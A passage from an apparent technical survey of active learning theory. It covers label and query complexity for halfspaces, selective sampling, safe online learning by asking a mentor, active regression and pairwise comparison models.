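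In d dimensions, the learner can pick a reference point x₀ with f(x₀) above zero and request the label of v − t·x₀, which shows whether f(v)/f(x₀) is larger than t. A binary search over t then measures the ratio. Repeating this for d perpendicular directions v locates the boundary approximately. But some examples may lie extremely close to the boundary, so no fixed precision is enough to label every possible set of n points. Labeling all n points is equivalent to finding which cell of an arrangement of n hyperplanes contains an unknown point, a problem geometers call point location.

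Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Point Location and Active Learning*, solved this problem almost optimally. Their learner first stretches and rotates the space so that the unlabelled points spread out about equally in every direction, which changes no labels. It then finds a subspace in which the boundary is easy to measure. If this subspace has about k dimensions, roughly k questions, up to logarithmic factors, reveal the labels of a fraction k/d of the points. The cost of each batch is thus in proportion to the number of labels it settles. In total, the learner needs on the order of

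d log² d · log(n/δ)

questions, whereas the previous best method needed about d² log n and the one-bit limit is d log n. Under any distribution, a learner can reach error ε by labelling a large enough random sample in this way, which takes on the order of d log² d · log(d/(εδ)) questions.

The star number therefore no longer determines which classes allow exponential savings. For halfspaces in the plane it is infinite, but on the order of log(1/ε) made-up queries are enough. Intervals remain hard because only a point inside the interval receives a positive label, and inventing points doesn't make a tiny interval easier to hit. Wang and Dughmi looked for a measure that separates the two cases and found that the natural extension of the teaching dimension does not. In September 2026, they conjectured that what matters for infinite classes is roughly how many made-up queries it takes to halve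 the set of remaining candidates.

### Replacing made-up points with real ones

A large enough pool contains an example close to any point the learner might invent. For halfspaces and Gaussian examples, though, *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* proves a lower bound which implies that the pool would have to be exponentially large. If the smaller side of the boundary holds a fraction p of the examples, finding one of them takes about 1/p labels. When the number of dimensions, d, is high, random examples are almost perpendicular to one another, so finding one hardly helps the learner find the next. The learner needs about d of them before their average points towards the smaller side. With a pool that isn't exponentially large, the total is therefore about d/p labels.

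With made-up queries, about 1/p + d questions are enough, ignoring powers of log(1/ε). For d = 100 and p = 0.001, that is 1,100 questions, compared with 100,000 without them. The method runs in polynomial time and tolerates arbitrary label noise, with a final error of at most a constant times the best-in-class error, plus ε.

If the labels are perfect, the learner can also avoid the 1/p term by querying points extremely far from the centre, where both labels are common. This trick is fragile because nearly all Gaussian examples lie about √d from the centre, so the labels of points much farther away could all be meaningless without noticeably increasing the overall error rate.

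Given an unlimited pool, Sharma's learner avoids this lower bound by imitating point location. For separators through the origin, only an example's direction matters. If no hyperplane has positive probability, the learner can use unlabelled data to compute a margin such that every example in its sample is very probably at least that far from the true boundary. The margin determines how closely a real example must match a made-up one to replace it. If the distribution also covers every direction, the learner eventually finds a close enough match. An example in the opposite direction works too, since its label is reversed.

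Both conditions are necessary. Sharma constructs distributions that violate one or the other, on which a learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels even with an unlimited pool, while made-up queries need only about log(1/ε). When both conditions hold, the distribution affects how many examples must be drawn to find matches, but not the number of labels. On an evenly covered sphere in ten dimensions, finding an example within six degrees of a given direction or its opposite takes about 2.6 billion draws on average. Replacing made-up examples with real ones is therefore practical only when there are few dimensions.

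### A limited set of directions

*Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) restricts queries to points in the pool, which can be any set of points, but assumes that the boundary faces one of D known directions. A common case is the decision stump, which compares a single feature with a cut-off, as in "blood pressure above 140". With d features, there are d directions.

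Each direction puts the n examples in an order, and in the correct order the labels are a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s. A separate binary search in every order would take about D log n labels. Black and colleagues' learner instead searches all the orders together. With a constant number of labels, it either rules out a direction, because a 1 comes before a 0 in that order, or reduces the number of undecided examples by a constant factor. The former can happen at most D times and the latter about log n times, so the total is of order

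D + log n,

and no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. For 1,000 features and a million examples, leaving out constants, this is 1,020 labels instead of 20,000.

Limiting the boundary to a narrow range of directions would not help, because even an arbitrarily narrow cone contains enough directions to separate each of n points on a circle from the rest. The result does extend to some richer classes. Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions*, prove that on the order of d + log n labels are enough for decision trees with a constant number of leaves if each leaf has its own label. If the leaves share just two labels, even a tree with two levels of splits can require all n labels.

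### Asking for a counterexample

People who build classifiers often search for rare examples instead of relying on a random sample. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, give the example of a hate-speech filter. A random batch of text may contain no hate speech, but a web search quickly finds some.

In a search query, the learner presents its version space (the set of surviving rules), and the expert returns a labelled example that every rule in it gets wrong, or reports that there is none. The example has to contradict all of the rules because a counterexample to just one may be nearly useless. For instance, if the learner's current interval is slightly too wide, a mistake at its edge gives little information about any other point.

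Beygelzimer and colleagues' learner starts with a very simple class and moves to a richer one whenever a counterexample shows that no surviving rule fits. For intervals, it starts with the rule that labels everything negative. Any counterexample to that rule is a positive example, and two binary searches from it locate the interval's endpoints. This takes one search and on the order of log(1/ε) labels, instead of about 1/ε labels. For a union of k intervals, the learner needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches, or about 15 when k = 5 and ε = 0.001, and on the order of k³ log(1/ε) + k² log³(1/ε) labels.

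The guarantee depends on the expert finding a counterexample whenever one exists. A moderator who finds no more hate speech may have used the wrong search terms, in which case the learner would stop too early. A search may also take far more effort than a label, so the algorithm uses labels wherever they are enough.

In a region query, the learner asks the expert whether all the examples in a chosen region have a given label. With such queries, it can find a single positive stretch among 1,000 in about ten steps. But unless the expert can judge a whole region at a glance, checking whether the first 500 stretches are all negative could take as much work as labeling each one.

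### Strange questions and near-ties

The main practical objection to made-up examples is that people may be unable to label them. Kane and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Lang and Baum in which learning from queries about arbitrary points worked poorly. They suggest this is because realistic examples occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. For example, averaging the pixels of two photographs usually doesn't produce a realistic photograph.

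One remedy they discuss is to query only points close to real examples. Another is to have a generative model turn each of the learner's queries into a realistic example. This could make the queries intelligible, but the rule would then have to be simple in terms of the generative model's inputs, and the bounds for halfspaces apply only if the rule is linear in those inputs. Even with realistic queries, every binary search ends at the boundary, where examples are hard to label. A search between a clear image of a 3 and a clear image of an 8 leads to an image that could be either.

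Comparisons use only real examples, and people sometimes answer them more accurately than they label. But the learner in the plane has to find the example closest to the boundary, which may mean choosing between two that are almost equally close. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, study learning from an expert who makes mistakes and repeats them if asked the same question again.

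If every answer is correct with probability at least 1/2 + λ, the number of queries still grows only as a power of log(1/ε). The learner first finds the order that agrees best with the expert's comparisons. With high probability, this order puts every example within about log n places of its true position. From this order, the learner extracts a small set of examples whose labels and order are very probably correct, and it draws inferences only from those. However, the bound contains a factor of 1/λ¹⁰, which is about 9,500 if the expert errs 10% of the time and about a million at 25%.

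The exponential saving disappears if answers get closer to random as the examples get closer to a tie. If the probability of a correct answer exceeds one half by an amount proportional to the example's distance from the boundary (for labels) or to the difference between two examples' distances (for comparisons), any learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε queries, even when the boundary is a line in the plane. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the main remaining benefit of comparisons is reliability, because the learner can still avoid mistakes by leaving some examples unlabelled.

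Even perfect comparisons can't replace labels altogether, because they put the examples in order but don't show where the positive ones begin. *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) proves that finding this threshold takes at least as many labels as learning a noisy threshold on a line. If an examiner ranked 1,000 essays perfectly, the learner would still need pass-or-fail judgements on essays near the borderline to find the pass mark.

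## What can be saved when examples arrive one at a time and every error counts?

The bounds so far measure only the errors of the rule a learner returns at the end, not the mistakes it makes while learning. But many systems are in use while they learn, so those mistakes matter. Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan (2012), in *Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers*, give the example of a search engine that has to match millions of searches a day with candidate web pages. People can check only a few of these matches, but every bad match counts as a mistake, whether or not anyone checks it.

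In selective sampling, the learner predicts the label of each example as it arrives, then decides whether to request the true label. A wrong prediction counts as a mistake even if the learner never sees the true label. The learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule. The goal is to keep both regret and the number of requested labels low. CAL also processes a stream, but its label bounds assume that the examples arrive in random order. In selective sampling, an adversary may choose the examples, and in the hardest version it may also choose the labels.

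### Buying labels at random

Suppose the learner can choose among N rules over n rounds. (This literature calls the rules "experts", but they only make predictions and do not supply the labels.) A learner that sees every label can give each rule a weight, lower the weight whenever the rule errs, and follow a rule picked at random with probability proportional to its weight. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) restate the classical result that this method's expected regret is at most √(n ln N/2), whatever the examples and labels.

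Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, studied a learner that can afford only m labels. It can buy each label with probability m/n and update its weights only in those rounds. Its regret over the roughly m labelled rounds is at most about √(m ln N/2). These rounds are a random sample of all n, so the total regret is about n/m times as large:

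n√(ln N/(2m)).

With 1,000 rules and a million rounds, a learner that requests every label has a regret of at most about 1,860 mistakes. With 10,000 labels, a hundredth as many, the bound is ten times higher, at about 18,600 mistakes, or 1.9% of rounds. For a fixed number of rules, the bound on average regret per round depends only on the number of labels, so 10,000 labels would also keep average regret to at most about 1.9% over a billion rounds.

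According to Castro and colleagues, the 2005 paper also proves a lower bound of order n√(ln N/m). Against an adversary, no method of choosing which examples to label beats choosing them by coin flips by more than a constant factor. To keep regret at order √n, as a learner with every label does, a learner has to request a fixed fraction of all labels, which rules out an exponential saving. As in the agnostic setting, the learner can't tell from m labels which of two nearly equal rules is better, and here not knowing adds to its regret in every round.

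A learner can manage with very few labels if its only goal is for average regret to fall to zero over an endless stream. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that this is possible if the number of labels grows slightly faster than log n, where n is the number of examples seen so far.

### Asking more often when the rules disagree

Requesting labels by coin flip wastes labels on easy streams. Suppose one of the N rules never errs, and the learner predicts with the majority of the rules it hasn't yet seen err. If it requests every label, each of its mistakes eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so it makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or nine for 1,000 rules.

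Castro and colleagues show that the learner can skip many labels and still make at most log₂ N mistakes on average. When a minority, making up a fraction a of the remaining rules, disagrees with the rest, the learner requests the label with probability 1/log₂(1/a). This probability is 1 for an even split, 1/2 when a quarter of the rules disagree and 1/10 when one rule in 1,024 does. If the minority is right, the label eliminates all the other rules, which is equivalent to log₂(1/a) halvings. Multiplying by the probability of requesting the label gives an average of one halving per mistake, the same as before. The learner can request labels less often when the rules nearly all agree because a label showing that the majority is wrong would eliminate nearly all of them.

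If every rule makes mistakes, the learner can instead request each label with probability of about 4A(1 − A), where A is the weighted share of rules that predict 1. It then requests every label when the weights are evenly split, 36% of labels when they are split 90–10, and 4% when they are split 99–1. Its regret bound is still √(n ln N/2). An adversary can still force it to request most labels by keeping the rules divided. But if one rule's expected error is at least Δ lower than every other's in each round, that rule soon holds nearly all the weight, and about √n/Δ² labels are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 million rounds and Δ = 0.1, that is a million labels, or 1%.

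### Confident mistakes teach linear rules more

Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, use a similar trade-off for the perceptron. With w as its current vector, the size of w·x, called the margin, serves as a measure of confidence. The learner buys the label with probability

b/(b + |w·x|),

where b is a constant chosen in advance. With b = 0.5, it always buys the label at margin 0, half the time at 0.5 and a tenth of the time at 4.5. If the label reveals a mistake, the learner makes the usual perceptron correction.

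The number of mistakes is limited because each correction brings w closer to a multiple of the true separator, and correcting a more confident mistake brings it closer by more. Suppose the examples have length one and all lie at least 0.1 from the true boundary. In the proof, total progress is then at most 50 units. When the learner makes a mistake at margin |w·x|, it requests the label with probability b/(b + |w·x|), and the resulting correction contributes at least b + |w·x| units. Each mistake therefore contributes at least b units on average, even though the learner does not request every label. With b = 0.5, the expected number of mistakes is at most 50/0.5 = 100, the same as the standard bound for a perceptron that sees every label.

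This result bounds the number of mistakes but not the number of labels, so in principle the learner might request nearly every label. In experiments on text, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found that it requested substantially fewer labels and predicted about as well as a learner that saw them all.

### Bounding mistakes and labels together

To bound both quantities, Dekel and colleagues limit the adversary. It may still choose any examples of length at most one, even in response to the learner's behaviour, but the expert labels x positive with probability (1 + u·x)/2 for some fixed, unknown vector u. If u·x is 0.2, the label is positive with probability 0.6.

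The learner fits u by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. For each example, this gives an estimate of u·x and a margin of error, and the learner requests the label only if the margin of error leaves the sign of u·x uncertain. This margin is small for examples that resemble those whose labels it has already requested, and larger for examples that point in a new direction.

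Let n_ε be the number of near-ties, meaning rounds in which u·x lies between −ε and ε. For d features and any ε, the bounds are, up to constants and the dependence on δ,

regret ≤ ε·n_ε + d log n/ε,

labels ≤ n_ε + d² log² n/ε².

If there are no near-ties for some fixed ε, both bounds grow only with powers of log n, so lengthening the stream from a million rounds to a billion multiplies the label bound by only 2.25. Near-ties can use many labels but add little regret. With a million examples at u·x = 0.001, the learner might request labels for all of them, even though predicting every one wrongly would add only 1,000 to its expected regret.

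BBQ, an earlier method from 2009, has a setting κ between 0 and 1 that controls the trade-off between labels and regret. Dekel and colleagues report that it requests on the order of d·n^κ·log n labels and that its regret includes a term n^(1−κ)/ε. For d = 10, a million rounds and ε = 0.2, choosing κ = 1/3 gives about 14,000 labels and a regret term of 50,000, while κ = 1/2 gives 138,000 labels and 5,000. The 2012 method needs no such setting. For randomly drawn examples with Tsybakov noise, it also achieves the best possible rate for active learning, up to logarithmic factors.

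Dekel and colleagues also consider several teachers with different areas of expertise. For example, a hockey fan knows that the Kings' website is a bad match for a search about New York's team, but another teacher may wrongly believe it is a good one. Because teachers can be wrong without knowing it, the learner estimates their reliability from how consistent their labels are in different regions of the input space, rather than asking how confident they are. It then requests labels only from teachers who seem to be experts on the current example.

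### Beyond linear rules

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach to any class of functions for which a regression routine can make good predictions as the data arrive. The learner requests a label only if some function that fits the earlier labels about as well as the current one could favour a different answer. The regret bound has the same form as before, but with d log n replaced by the routine's regret, which for a finite class is about the logarithm of the number of functions.

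The label bound also contains the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of examples such that, for each example, some function is close to the true one on all earlier examples but clearly different on that one. For linear functions of d features, the eluder dimension is of order d. The star number is never larger than the eluder dimension, because its definition also requires each function to agree with the true one on the later examples. For thresholds on the real line, the star number is two but the eluder dimension is infinite, since an adversary can keep presenting points closer to the cut-off. If the examples are drawn at random instead, a version of the disagreement coefficient replaces the eluder dimension in the bound.

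Sekhari and colleagues prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. For a million rounds, there is a class of 1,000 functions for which any learner that requests fewer than 1,000 labels can have a regret of at least 1,000, even without near-ties. The learner must again find a single exception, and if it fails, it errs each time that exception comes up, here about 1,000 times.

Their results also cover imitation learning, where each action affects which situation comes next, as in steering a robot. If the expert's answers are noisy, the number of recorded demonstrations needed to learn from them alone can grow exponentially with the length of the task. A learner that can ask the expert questions during the task avoids this growth.

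### Asking for help when errors are irreparable

Low regret still permits individual mistakes, and a surgical robot may not recover from even one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give each action a probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply these probabilities to get the chance that the agent never causes one. The agent can ask a mentor what to do before it acts, and receives no other feedback. Its regret is the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The goal is for total regret, not just the average per round, to approach zero as the number of rounds n grows, while the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help also approaches zero.

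Plaut and colleagues assume that advice carries over to similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a situation at distance r, its probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round differs from the mentor's by at most Lr, for some constant L. This assumption alone does not ensure that an agent can avoid catastrophe while rarely asking for help. Suppose that situations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the interval is divided into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own safe action. The wrong action causes a catastrophe with probability 0.00005 in the middle of a section, where it is most dangerous, and 0.000025 on average. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times in a million rounds knows the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. If it guesses in the rest, it acts wrongly about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about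 one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated in any small region. It could then avoid all mistakes by asking whenever the remaining policies disagree, as CAL does, but for a class such as intervals it might have to ask in nearly every round. The agent of Plaut and colleagues instead accepts a few mistakes. It limits their number by learning the mentor's policy from help requested at random times, much as in label-efficient prediction. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also asks for help before taking any action that it hasn't seen the mentor take in a similar situation.

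*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that asks for help less often. Suppose one number describes each situation, there are a million rounds, and d and L are both 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 31,600 random requests and still makes about 32 mistakes. It treats situations within 0.001 of each other as similar, so checking for unfamiliar ones takes about 1,000 more requests. Each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe, for a total of about 0.032. The 2024 bounds give a lower risk, about 0.01, but require 100,000 requests.

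If k numbers describe each situation, about n^((2k+1)/(2k+2)) requests are needed, because covering a space with examples becomes much harder as the number of dimensions grows:

| Dimensions k | Share of a million rounds with a request | Rounds before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 5 | 32% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

The 2025 paper also covers agents that earn rewards in an environment where some actions have permanent effects. Suppose one of two doors leads to high reward forever and the other to none. An agent without help can't tell which is which, and may not be able to go back after trying one. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that picks the wrong door keeps accumulating regret. They apply the bound on catastrophes to the risk that an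 action takes the agent somewhere worse than the mentor's would. If this risk totals 0.032 over the whole run, the agent loses at most about 0.032 of the maximum reward per round on average. The bound guarantees only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor, so it is weak if the mentor is poor.

Asking before acting can also reduce ordinary regret. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) considers queries that reveal the best action in time to take it. With 1,000 possible actions, a million rounds and 100,000 queries, its regret bound is about 1,400. The part of the bound that shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries would give 23,500 on its own.

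Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires heavy computation and a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, but detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still a major open problem. They expect that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of requests, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking the mentor.

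## How much can selection save when the label is a real number?

Experts often answer with a number instead of a category, as when an examiner marks an essay or a laboratory measures a patient's response to a drug. If such labels contain no noise, very few are needed. Two points determine a straight line, and d suitable labels determine any linear function with d coefficients. With noise, the error falls only gradually as labels are added, and no choice of examples can make it fall exponentially.

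Averaging n measurements of a single unknown quantity, each with independent noise of variance σ², gives an expected squared error of σ²/n, so reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many labels. With d coefficients to estimate, the error is about dσ²/n.

Noisy binary search avoids this because the learner can always query an example where the remaining candidates differ on which label is more likely, so labels stay informative throughout the search. But linear functions that are close to each other make similar predictions on all typical examples. If two candidates differ by Δ on an example, it takes about σ²/Δ² labels there to tell them apart, so each label reveals less as the learner gets closer to the true function.

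*Active Regression via Linear-Sample Sparsification* (Chen and Price, 2017) turns this into a lower bound. The unknown function is 1 or −1 at each of d equally common points, and the noise has variance 1/ε. By the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which limits how much information a noisy signal can carry, one label provides at most ½ log₂(1 + ε) bits, or about 0.007 bits when ε = 0.01. This limit holds at every point, whatever the earlier answers were, so choosing points adaptively can't raise it. Finding a good approximation to the function takes a number of bits proportional to d, so it takes on the order of d/ε labels.

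### A rare group of patients

In linear regression, the prediction for an example with features x is w·x, where w is the vector of coefficients. If the model is correct, the least-squares estimate of w from n labels has covariance

σ²(x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)⁻¹.

Each label adds one term to the sum, and that term depends on the example but not on the label's value, so the learner can plan all its requests in advance.

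Suppose one patient in 1,000 carries a gene variant, and the model has one coefficient for the average response of carriers and another for everyone else. A random sample of 1,000 patients contains no carriers 37% of the time, in which case the learner cannot estimate the carriers' coefficient. Finding 500 carriers by random sampling takes about 500,000 labels. A learner that selects 500 carriers and 500 others needs only 1,000 labels to estimate each coefficient with variance σ²/500.

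The saving is much smaller if only the average error over all patients matters. In a large random sample of n patients, the carriers' coefficient has variance σ²/(0.001n), but carriers are only 0.001 of all patients, so they contribute σ²/n to the average error. The other patients contribute about as much, for a total of 2σ²/n. Splitting the labels equally between the two groups gives the same total. The best split assigns about 3% of the labels to carriers and reduces the total to 1.06σ²/n.

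Statisticians call the study of such choices optimal design. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the matrix sum above, and an A-optimal design minimises the trace of its inverse. Both would split the labels equally here. *Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues, 2015) instead minimises the expected error over the pool, which gives the 3% split. It proves that no other sampling plan followed by maximum likelihood estimation does better, apart from terms that become negligible as n grows.

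### Leverage scores

For more complicated data, leverage scores identify the examples that a random sample can't afford to miss. The score of example i is the largest share of the pool's total squared predictions that any linear function can place on it:

ℓᵢ = max over w of (w·xᵢ)² / Σⱼ(w·xⱼ)².

The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to d if no feature is redundant. In a pool of a million patients with 1,000 carriers, each carrier has a score of 1/1,000, because the total of a function that is zero for everyone else is divided equally among the carriers. Every other patient has a score of 1/999,000.

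*Improved Leverage Score Sampling for Constrained Active Linear Regression* (Gajjar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. The learner draws examples with probability proportional to their scores and requests their labels. In this case, half of the examples drawn are carriers. The learner then fits the function by least squares, weighting each example by one over its sampling probability so that the oversampled rare group doesn't distort the fit.

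The guarantee requires no assumptions about the labels. With about d log d + d/ε labels, the total squared error is at most 1 + ε times that of the best linear function, so ε is now a relative error. The d log d term arises because independent draws often repeat directions already sampled. With 100 equally common, mutually perpendicular directions, it takes 519 draws on average to sample each at least once. Chen and Price avoid the d log d term by adjusting the sampling probabilities after each draw, which reduces the number of labels needed to order d/ε and matches their lower bound.

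Uniform random sampling takes on the order of K log d + K/ε labels, where K is the largest leverage score multiplied by the size of the pool. For the patients, K is 1,000. The worst case occurs when only the carriers' responses are unpredictable. For ε = 0.1, the learner has to estimate the carriers' average response with a squared error of a tenth of the variance of their responses, which takes ten carriers. Random sampling needs about 10,000 labels to include ten carriers, while leverage-score sampling needs about 20.

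Rare directions can also arise when no group is rare. For example, a polynomial with d coefficients can rise steeply near the ends of an interval, where few random points fall. According to Chen and Price, uniform sampling needs on the order of d² labels to come within a constant factor of the best polynomial, while their method needs on the order of d. For d = 20, ignoring constants, uniform sampling needs 400 labels and their method needs 20.

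Prior knowledge can reduce the number of labels further. A coefficient known to be tiny is hardly worth measuring. Gajjar and colleagues replace d with an effective dimension, which for uncorrelated features of equal scale is the sum of 1/(1 + λ/R²) over all coefficients. R limits the size of a coefficient, and λ sets how strongly the sampling takes these limits into account. If λ/R² is 0.01 for five coefficients and 100 for another 95, the effective dimension is about six instead of 100.

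### Unequal noise and other kinds of loss

Selection can save more when some labels are much noisier than others. Sabato and Munos (2014), in *Active Regression by Stratification*, show that the largest possible reduction in labels approaches a factor of

E[ψ²]/(E[ψ])²,

where ψ(x) is the typical error of the best linear function at x, multiplied by the square root of the example's leverage. If all examples have equal leverage and equal noise, the factor is one and selection saves nothing. If 1% of examples have noise with a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have a standard deviation of one, it is about 25. The learner should then spend half of its labels on the noisy 1%. It can't simply avoid them, because Sabato and Munos allow for misspecification, and the best linear fit then depends on the average label in every region.

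The learner doesn't know where the noise is, so it has to use some labels to find out. Sabato and Munos's algorithm uses m^(4/5) of a budget of m labels for this, which is 10,000 when the budget is 100,000. The error still falls in proportion to 1/m.

The number of labels needed also depends on how error is measured. *Active Linear Regression for $\ell_p$ Norms and Beyond* (Musco, Musco and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that minimise the sum of the errors' p-th powers. Up to logarithmic factors, they need d/ε² labels for absolute error (p = 1) and d/ε for 1 < p ≤ 2. For larger p, the upper bound is d^(p/2)/εᵖ. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 labels for absolute error, 1,000 for squared error and an upper bound of 100 million for p = 4.

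The difference between absolute and squared error already appears when the learner fits a single number to labels of 0 and 1. The more common label minimises absolute error, and if the two are almost equally common, identifying it takes about 1/ε² labels. To minimise squared error, the learner only needs to estimate the average, and the relative excess error after n labels is about 1/n.

Musco and colleagues also explain why the learner must choose at random when the labels can be arbitrary. If an adversary knew which examples the learner would query, it could put all the misleading labels on those examples. Adaptive queries appear to add little. *Active Regression for Single-Index Models with Unknown Link Functions* (2026) shows that non-adaptive queries still suffice when a linear function is passed through an unknown curve, and that learning the curve adds only logarithmic factors.

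### Smooth functions and sudden jumps

Selection can save more labels when most of what the learner doesn't know lies in a small region. *Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning* (Castro, Willett and Nowak, 2005) compares two kinds of function on a D-dimensional cube, both measured with Gaussian noise.

For functions with smoothness β, which roughly counts how many bounded derivatives they have, the best possible squared error is of order

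n^(−2β/(2β+D))

whether or not the learner chooses where to measure. To see why, divide the cube into M cells and let the function have a small bump in each, pointing up or down. Smoothness limits the height of a bump to about M^(−β/D). With n/M labels per cell, the learner can't determine the direction of bumps whose squared height is below about M/n. Setting the two equal gives the rate above. The directions are independent and every cell matters equally, so the learner has no reason to favour one cell over another.

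The other kind of function is constant except for jumps along a boundary, like a map of two soil types. A passive learner's n points are about n^(−1/D) apart, so it can locate the boundary only to within that distance. The uncertain strip around the boundary therefore has a volume of about n^(−1/D), and the squared error is of the same order.

An active learner can concentrate its labels on the boundary, which has only D − 1 dimensions. When the boundary is the graph of a function, the learner can divide the cube into thin columns that cross it and run a noisy binary search along each. There are about h^(−(D−1)) columns of width h, and locating the jump to within h takes only a logarithmic number of labels in each. With n labels, h and the squared error can be as small as n^(−1/(D−1)), up to logarithmic factors. In one dimension there is a single column, and the error falls exponentially,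 as it does for thresholds.

General boundaries need another method because a column may cross them several times or not at all. Castro and colleagues spend half of the labels on a coarse preview of the whole cube and the other half near the places where the preview finds a boundary. For boundaries without sharp cusps, this achieves a rate of n^(−1/(D−1+1/D)), and further rounds bring it as close to the limit as desired. With 10,000 labels, leaving out constants and logarithms, the squared errors are:

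| Dimensions D | Passive | Preview and refinement | Limit for active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The gain shrinks in higher dimensions because the boundary becomes nearly as hard to cover as the whole cube. The method also depends on the preview, since any stretch of boundary that the preview misses receives no further labels.

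### Finding where a function changes

Logistic regression combines a search with ordinary estimation. It models the probability that a label is 1 as 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), so the labels are binary but the quantity to estimate is a real number. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (Zhou, Price and Nguyen, 2025) gives an example with N points in a row, where the probability rises from near zero to near one within a few points of an unknown position. For N = 1,000,000, an active learner can find this region in about 20 steps of binary search, with repeated queries at each step. A passive learner needs on the order of a million labels because hardly any random points fall in the region. After the search, halving the typical error in the probabilities takes the active learner about four times as many labels, as in ordinary estimation.

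Like Price and Zhou's algorithm for classification, their general method weights the candidate functions and queries points on which they disagree. It uses two independent labels at each point, because a single label may not increase the true function's share of the weight. Suppose nearly all the weight is split equally between a function that predicts 1 with certainty and another that predicts 0 with certainty, while the true probability is one half. One label eliminates one of the two but leaves the true function's share unchanged. Two labels differ half of the time, and then they eliminate both. If the best learner for a particular problem needs m labels to reach half the target error, Zhou and colleagues' method needs at most a fixed power of m, times d² and logarithmic factors, to come within a constant factor of the target.

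Learning a ReLU (rectified linear unit) requires a similar search. A ReLU is a basic component of neural networks that outputs zero until w·x exceeds a threshold and then rises linearly. If a fraction p of examples have non-zero values, finding one takes about 1/p labels, as with halfspaces that have a small side. Without noise, a learner that can make up examples then needs only about d more labels.

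*Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) extends this to arbitrary label errors when the examples are Gaussian. Its efficient algorithm needs d + min{1/p, 1/ε} membership queries, up to logarithmic factors. A pool-based learner again needs about d/p labels, even without noise, unless its pool is enormous. The d term in the query count grows only logarithmically in 1/ε because the final error is allowed to be a constant multiple of the best ReLU's, so the learner doesn't have to average the noise away.

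### Comparing pairs

An expert who finds it hard to give a number may still be able to say which of two items is better. The Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, assigns each item a score and assumes that item i beats item j with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))),

where rᵢ and rⱼ are their scores. A gap of zero gives even odds, and a gap of 2.2 gives the better item a 90% chance. Only gaps matter, since adding the same number to every score changes nothing.

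If every item has its own score, 1,000 items have 999 independent score differences to estimate. The model can instead predict scores from d features, as reward models do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls this Bradley–Terry regression to distinguish it from estimating each score separately. If an item with features φ has score w·φ, a comparison of items i and j is a logistic regression example with features x = φᵢ − φⱼ.

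Fisher information measures how much an answer helps to estimate the unknown coefficients. After many answers, the inverse of their total information is approximately the covariance of the estimate. A numerical rating with noise variance σ² has information φφᵀ/σ², and a comparison has

p(1 − p)xxᵀ.

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the binary answer. It is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 when one item wins 99% of the time. A comparison at even odds therefore gives as much information about the score gap as a direct measurement with noise variance 4. With n comparisons, as with n direct measurements, the squared error falls only in proportion to 1/n.

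For separate scores, the formula favours closely matched pairs, but these are hard to rank because each answer is nearly random.

With features, the best pairs may be less closely matched, because two items with identical features have x = 0 and comparing them reveals nothing. Suppose a single feature determines the score, with an unknown coefficient w whose true value is one:

| Chance that the better item wins | Difference in the feature | p(1 − p) | Information about w |
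|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.248 | 0.010 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.188 | 0.23 |
| 92% | 2.4 | 0.074 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.21 |

The most useful pairs here are ones where the better item wins about 92% of the time. One such comparison is as useful as 44 comparisons of pairs where the better item wins 55% of the time.

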